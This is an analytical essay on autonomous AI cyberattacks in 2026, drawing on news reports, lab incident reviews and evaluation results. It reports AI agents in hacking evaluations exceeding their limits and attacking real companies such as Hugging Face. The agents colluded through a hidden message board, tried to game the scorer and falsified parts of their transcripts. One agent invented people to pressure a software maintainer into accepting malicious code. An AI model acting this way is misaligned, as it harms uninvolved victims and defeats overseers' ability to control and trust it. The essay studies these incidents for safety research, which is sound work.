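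Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that the automated stages were discovering the vulnerability, writing the exploit, and using it to gain unauthorised access to organisations. Google does not claim that AI ran a whole intrusion. The server also held scripts for use after a break-in, but a person may have run those. It also held data stolen from victims, although NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not establish that an exploit from this system led to the theft. Google did not name the operator or the victims, or say how many victims there were.

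The task was also easier than finding an unknown flaw, because each update gave the agents a clue. The likely victims were organisations that had not yet installed the update. A comment in Russian in one of the system's files described the system as a "pilot", so its operator may still have been testing it.

Some coverage claimed more than Google did. TechRadar's *Google says autonomous AI tools can now exploit fresh patches in minutes* reported that the company had seen "the first fully autonomous cyberattack", and LB.ua called it possibly the first fully automated attack in history. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more careful, telling Information Age that the system was set up to go from a published fix to an attempted break-in without a person steering each step.

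Even this narrower claim counts against the upper-bound argument. Someone who noticed in December 2025 that a person had always helped to find or exploit the flaw might have concluded that AI could not do both alone. By Google's account, that conclusion was out of date within a year. By then, models had improved and somebody had built a suitable scaffold. We don't know how much each contributed, and the models of December 2025 might already have managed both steps with the same scaffold.

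### Attack frameworks that anyone can download

Attackers no longer have to build such a scaffold themselves. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* lists five frameworks that Google saw attackers use or test: ARTEX, CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and HexStrike AI. These frameworks can find relatively simple flaws and adjust their next steps based on earlier results. Google says that for now they "trade stealth for velocity", which gives defenders traces to look for.

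On 13 November, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, which a developer had released in July 2026 for authorised security testing. Attackers had been using it since at least August. Some gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect it to one, most often a cheap version of DeepSeek with no observable safeguards against requests framed as security testing. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* explains that the user states an objective in plain language and agents turn it into commands. The developer withdrew the software on 8 October, but copies still circulate.

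Public frameworks change where the human help comes from. GTG-1002 had to build its own framework, but Anthropic now says that public ones such as PentAGI give anyone who downloads them much of the same scaffolding. A person still supplied the skill, but that person may never have met the attacker and finished the work before the attack began, so it counts towards A. An upper limit inferred from last year's misuse can be wrong this year because somebody published better software, even if the models haven't changed.

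The frameworks still fail against most targets. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the Chinese espionage group Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. (The Vanguard USA has the group breaching about 140 targets in 11 days. Both articles cite the security firm CrowdStrike, and one of them may have confused targets with victims.)

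Accounts of an October attack on customers of the software company ConnectWise disagree in the same way. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customers' systems, while NDTV Profit writes that they tried to sign in to that many. iAfrica also refers to attempts and adds that the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 compromised systems. If both figures are right, the attackers got into at least 7 per cent of the systems they tried.

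At those rates, a large number of attempts makes up for the low chance of success. But the rates are for people using ARTEX. An operator may have taken over whenever the agents found something promising, in which case ARTEX alone would have compromised fewer targets.

### One attacker with and without an agent

The Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek attacked some systems by hand and left others to an AI agent. Unit 42 recovered the records of one session from May 2026, in which the agent was given a task and, as far as the records show, no further instructions. When its first approach failed, the agent dropped the remaining targets as not worth the effort, searched for a more promising flaw and started again. It sampled about 100 of some 25,000 possible targets and found three with vulnerable software, but got into none of them. The hacker, working by hand, stole data from three organisations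 and ran commands on 11 other systems.

The failure of the attacks without a person may not support the upper bound, because the hacker used different flaws against different targets. Those differences could explain why he succeeded and the agent failed. His manual attacks also relied on conventional tools, so they are better evidence of what he could do without a model than of what the two could do together.

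Unit 42 believes that the agent nearly succeeded, because the targets' settings happened to block its attacks and weaker settings would have let it in. This may overstate how close the agent came, since finding targets with weak settings is part of an attacker's skill, and Unit 42 belongs to a company that sells protection against such attacks. However, the agent recovered from its first failure without help, and recovering from failures is one of the things AI is supposed to need people for.

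While carrying out one of the hacker's commands, the agent carelessly made his entire working folder public, including the records of its own attacks, which is how Unit 42 was able to read them. A careful person would probably have shared only the files that were needed. Finding out whether the agent was also worse at breaking in would require running it against copies of the systems that the hacker breached by hand.

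## Test runs that attacked real systems without a human attacker

Records of misuse rarely show what a model would have done without an attacker directing it. Three sets of test runs in 2026 are better evidence because they had no attacker. The AI agents were taking hacking tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, but went beyond those tests and acted against real companies and people.

These incidents began as capability evaluations, but the targets were real and had not agreed to take part. They also differ from misuse because no person intended the attacks, so nobody was steering the agents or correcting their mistakes. These attacks should have failed if AI attacks succeed only because people supply the competence that models lack.

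### Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack on a test program. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw could not be turned into a working attack. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to leave each other messages, and many of them began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

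Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of its production workers, the programs that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, the agents took under 13 hours to go from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access in several parts of the company's systems.

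OpenAI let three researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

About 58 per cent of the agents on the board joined the attack, but no more than 3.5 per cent of all the agents launched did (taking "tens of thousands" to mean at least 20,000). Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined. An agent that never found the board had little opportunity to join, so the 3.5 per cent figure doesn't show that most agents would have refused.

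The agents chose Hugging Face as a target, found working login details for it and recovered from failures without human help. They also managed themselves, whereas a human operator did the managing in the GTG-1002 campaign. One agent sent roughly a tenth of the work assignments on the board while it was active, and others passed on parts of their work. Because the results would help the other agents, some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task.

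By 13 July, the agents still had not found what they were after, a general way to fool the scorer. They already knew how to produce the answers but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

### Anthropic's review and AISI's live-internet runs

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six of those runs, or about one run in 23,500. Each incident involved a different model and a different victim. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a faulty set-up gave them access.

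Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or other live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company and stopped after concluding the company was real. All three used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so these incidents are much weaker evidence of advanced hacking skill than the attack on Hugging Face.

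Anthropic (2026) later found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of runs that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The total is now seven runs. Seven in 481 million isn't a useful estimate of how often Claude would do this, because most of those transcripts came from other kinds of work and gave the model no similar opportunity. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had a hacking task, an open internet connection and no way to finish the task as intended.

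AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one challenge with seven models in late July. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. The agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

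AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI adds that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to think it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

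Mythos 5 was used in 43 of the 122 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. Of the 10 runs in which a model overstepped, nine were Mythos 5's (21 per cent of its runs) and one was Sol's (3 per cent). But we can't treat the nine runs as independent decisions, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

### What the laboratories supplied

Nobody supplied technical skill during these attacks, but the laboratories had provided a great deal beforehand.

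| What the laboratory supplied | Could an attacker get it? | Could a model acting alone get it? |
|---|---|---|
| A task | Yes | Only by misreading a task or pursuing a goal that nobody gave it |
| A strong model | Yes, if it is on sale; OpenAI's internal model only by theft | It needs no other model, but it does need computers to run on |
| Computing for many agents | Yes, with money or stolen accounts | It can use what the test provides, and might steal more |
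| Tools and scaffold | Yes, including free attack frameworks | Usually there from the start |
| Relaxed safeguards | By getting past them, or by using a model without any | Only if somebody has switched them off or it finds a way round them |
| Internet access, or faulty isolation | Yes, an ordinary connection is enough | Only if somebody allows it or the isolation fails |

The model may have been the hardest of these to obtain. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can buy, had a smaller part, although one of its agents also ran commands on a Hugging Face worker. Opus 4.7 had also been released. An attacker could therefore have rented some of the models involved, though with their safeguards on.

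Computing on this scale would also be expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range cost $168. At that price, 1,200 agents would cost about $200,000 and 20,000 agents about $3.4 million. These estimates are rough because the model and the task were different. An intelligence service could afford such sums, but most thieves would have to charge them to stolen accounts.

During its attack, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an account. It tried several ways to get money for the number, all of which failed, and then found a free alternative. Although this is only one run, it suggests that a lack of money may slow a model acting alone but not stop it.

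Safeguards would probably have helped. Anthropic replayed the three incidents from its first report and found that the cyber classifiers on its released models would have blocked all of them. This was partly because the instructions openly described a hacking exercise, but the classifiers also flagged more than 40 per cent of the models' turns when given only the actions. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and most of the attackers whose logs Biasini studied got past the safeguards on several companies' models without any sophisticated technique.

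### Is only malicious intent missing?

Biasini took the Hugging Face attack as a sign that the capabilities exist and that "the only missing ingredient is malicious intent". This is largely right about technical competence, since the agents found flaws, combined them and moved through a real company's network without help from a human expert.

But malicious intent has always been common. Most of the users in Anthropic's sample of banned accounts wanted help with malware. If intent were all that was missing, some of them would already have carried out attacks like this one. They more likely lacked a model as capable as OpenAI's internal one, with its safeguards off, and the computing power to run hundreds of copies of it. The remark is also hard to reconcile with Biasini's own finding about skill, because skill would matter little if intent were enough.

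These obstacles may not last. With exploit_agent, somebody had already combined malicious intent with automated attacks. A criminal would also have to do more than break in. The agents did not have to sell data, negotiate a ransom or avoid arrest.

### How the incidents compare with misuse

As in criminal attacks, the targets were real systems with whatever defences they already had. Some of these defences worked: Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, a cautious maintainer stopped the attempt in AISI's runs, and the package registry removed Mythos 5's malicious software after about an hour. But the two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing. The agents attacked organisations that they happened to reach or that seemed relevant to their test, so the incidents provide little evidence about attacks on a well-guarded bank or power grid.

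OpenAI gave its agents several days and a lot of compute, but nobody tried to elicit their best performance at attacking Hugging Face, such as by writing prompts for that purpose or improving the scaffold after a failure. The attack therefore provides a lower bound on autonomous capability (A), which misuse seldom does.

This lower bound applies to the agents as a group. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents together reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. In Anthropic's incidents, each run involved a single agent working for between 10 and 34 hours. Those incidents support a more modest conclusion, that one agent can break into a weakly protected company.

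The agents were trying to score well on a test. OpenAI says the agents expected Hugging Face to have solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the messages and transcripts that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already sure their task had no solution. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way that nobody wanted.

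The agents did less damage than they could have because they were pursuing a score. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious. A thief with the same access could have demanded a ransom, but would also have stopped once the effort cost more than it earned. Hundreds of agents attacked a company for clues about a benchmark, and they didn't have to pay for the computing or fear arrest.

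We should be careful about inferring motives from what a model writes. In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of a simulation, but it has since withdrawn that explanation. Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

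The attack on Hugging Face is much easier to verify than most misuse because the victim and the developer had separate records of it, which the public never got for GTG-1002. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced an attack by an autonomous AI agent five days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. By then, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI then found that its agents had collected credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack.

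Wijk and colleagues could also read more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. But they had only six days, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The material was too much for three people to read, so they relied on AI for much of the analysis. This included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the two models under investigation and the only one of the two they could access.

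The logs were not entirely reliable, because the agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The falsifications the investigators found were small tests aimed at the scorer rather than at people, but the investigators could not rule out having missed better ones. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. None involved an agent effectively erasing evidence from its logs.

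The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full independent investigation should answer both questions. Anthropic has agreed to an eight-week METR investigation of its incidents, and AISI also plans an outside review. More evidence about OpenAI may come out in court. Khaama Press (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued the company in November over the incident, accusing it of inadequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. OpenAI rejects the allegations.

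### Why the rates can't be compared

A single unaided break-in is enough to show that a system of agents can do it. To learn how often a model tends to do such things, we need a rate, and the rate depends heavily on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol has at least four:

| Test | What counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber evaluations | Trying to cheat | 12.6% | Mythos Preview: 7.8% |
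| AISI's live-internet runs | Unsanctioned action on the internet | 2.9% (1 of 35) | Mythos 5: 20.9% (9 of 43) |
| AISI's supply-chain simulation | Completing an attack that nobody requested | 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% |
| OpenAI's version of ExploitGym | Going beyond the authorised target | 48.2% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.0% |

The cheating rates come from Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI counted as cheating any out-of-scope or forbidden action that an agent took to complete its task. Such actions could be far less serious than attacking a stranger. The last row is from a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model given a hard or impossible task would exceed its limits. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the version of Sol tested lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have.

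In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The simulations were a controlled counterpart to AISI's live runs, so AISI could compare the models without putting outsiders at risk or waiting for a real incident. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates and reports that AISI tested a pre-release version with the cyber classifiers off.

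Astra looks much worse than Sol in AISI's simulation but much better in OpenAI's test. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes it as better at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the system card also describes the unfavourable outside tests, which OpenAI's launch announcement left out. Both results may be accurate, since Astra could have learned to respect limits in situations like the Hugging Face incident without learning to do so in public software projects.

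Capability may explain part of the difference too. A model completes an unrequested attack only if it tries to and succeeds:

$$P(\text{completes}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{succeeds if it tries})$$

The first factor on the right is a propensity, and the second depends on capability. Suppose both models tried the attack in 30 per cent of runs, and Sol succeeded in 21 per cent of attempts and Astra in 97 per cent. They would complete the attack in about 6 and 29 per cent of runs, despite being equally inclined to attack. The same completion rates would result if both succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts but Sol tried in about 8 per cent of runs and Astra in about 37 per cent. The whole difference would then come from propensity.

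Astra is a better hacker than Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reports that Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed, though it did not solve most of the medium and hard challenges. Some of the rise from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent may therefore reflect greater skill. That is still a concern, because a model that rarely tries to attack but usually succeeds can do as much harm as one that often tries and fails.

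Training can change a model's propensity for harmful actions without much effect on its capability. OpenAI trained its internal research model while agents already had an unintended message board, so the model may have learned during training to look for other agents. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 without some environments that teach models to accept failure, and now considers that a mistake. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

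The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might mistake it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. AISI's simulation has the same problem, so it is better evidence of how Astra and Sol differ under those conditions than of how often either would attack a real software project.
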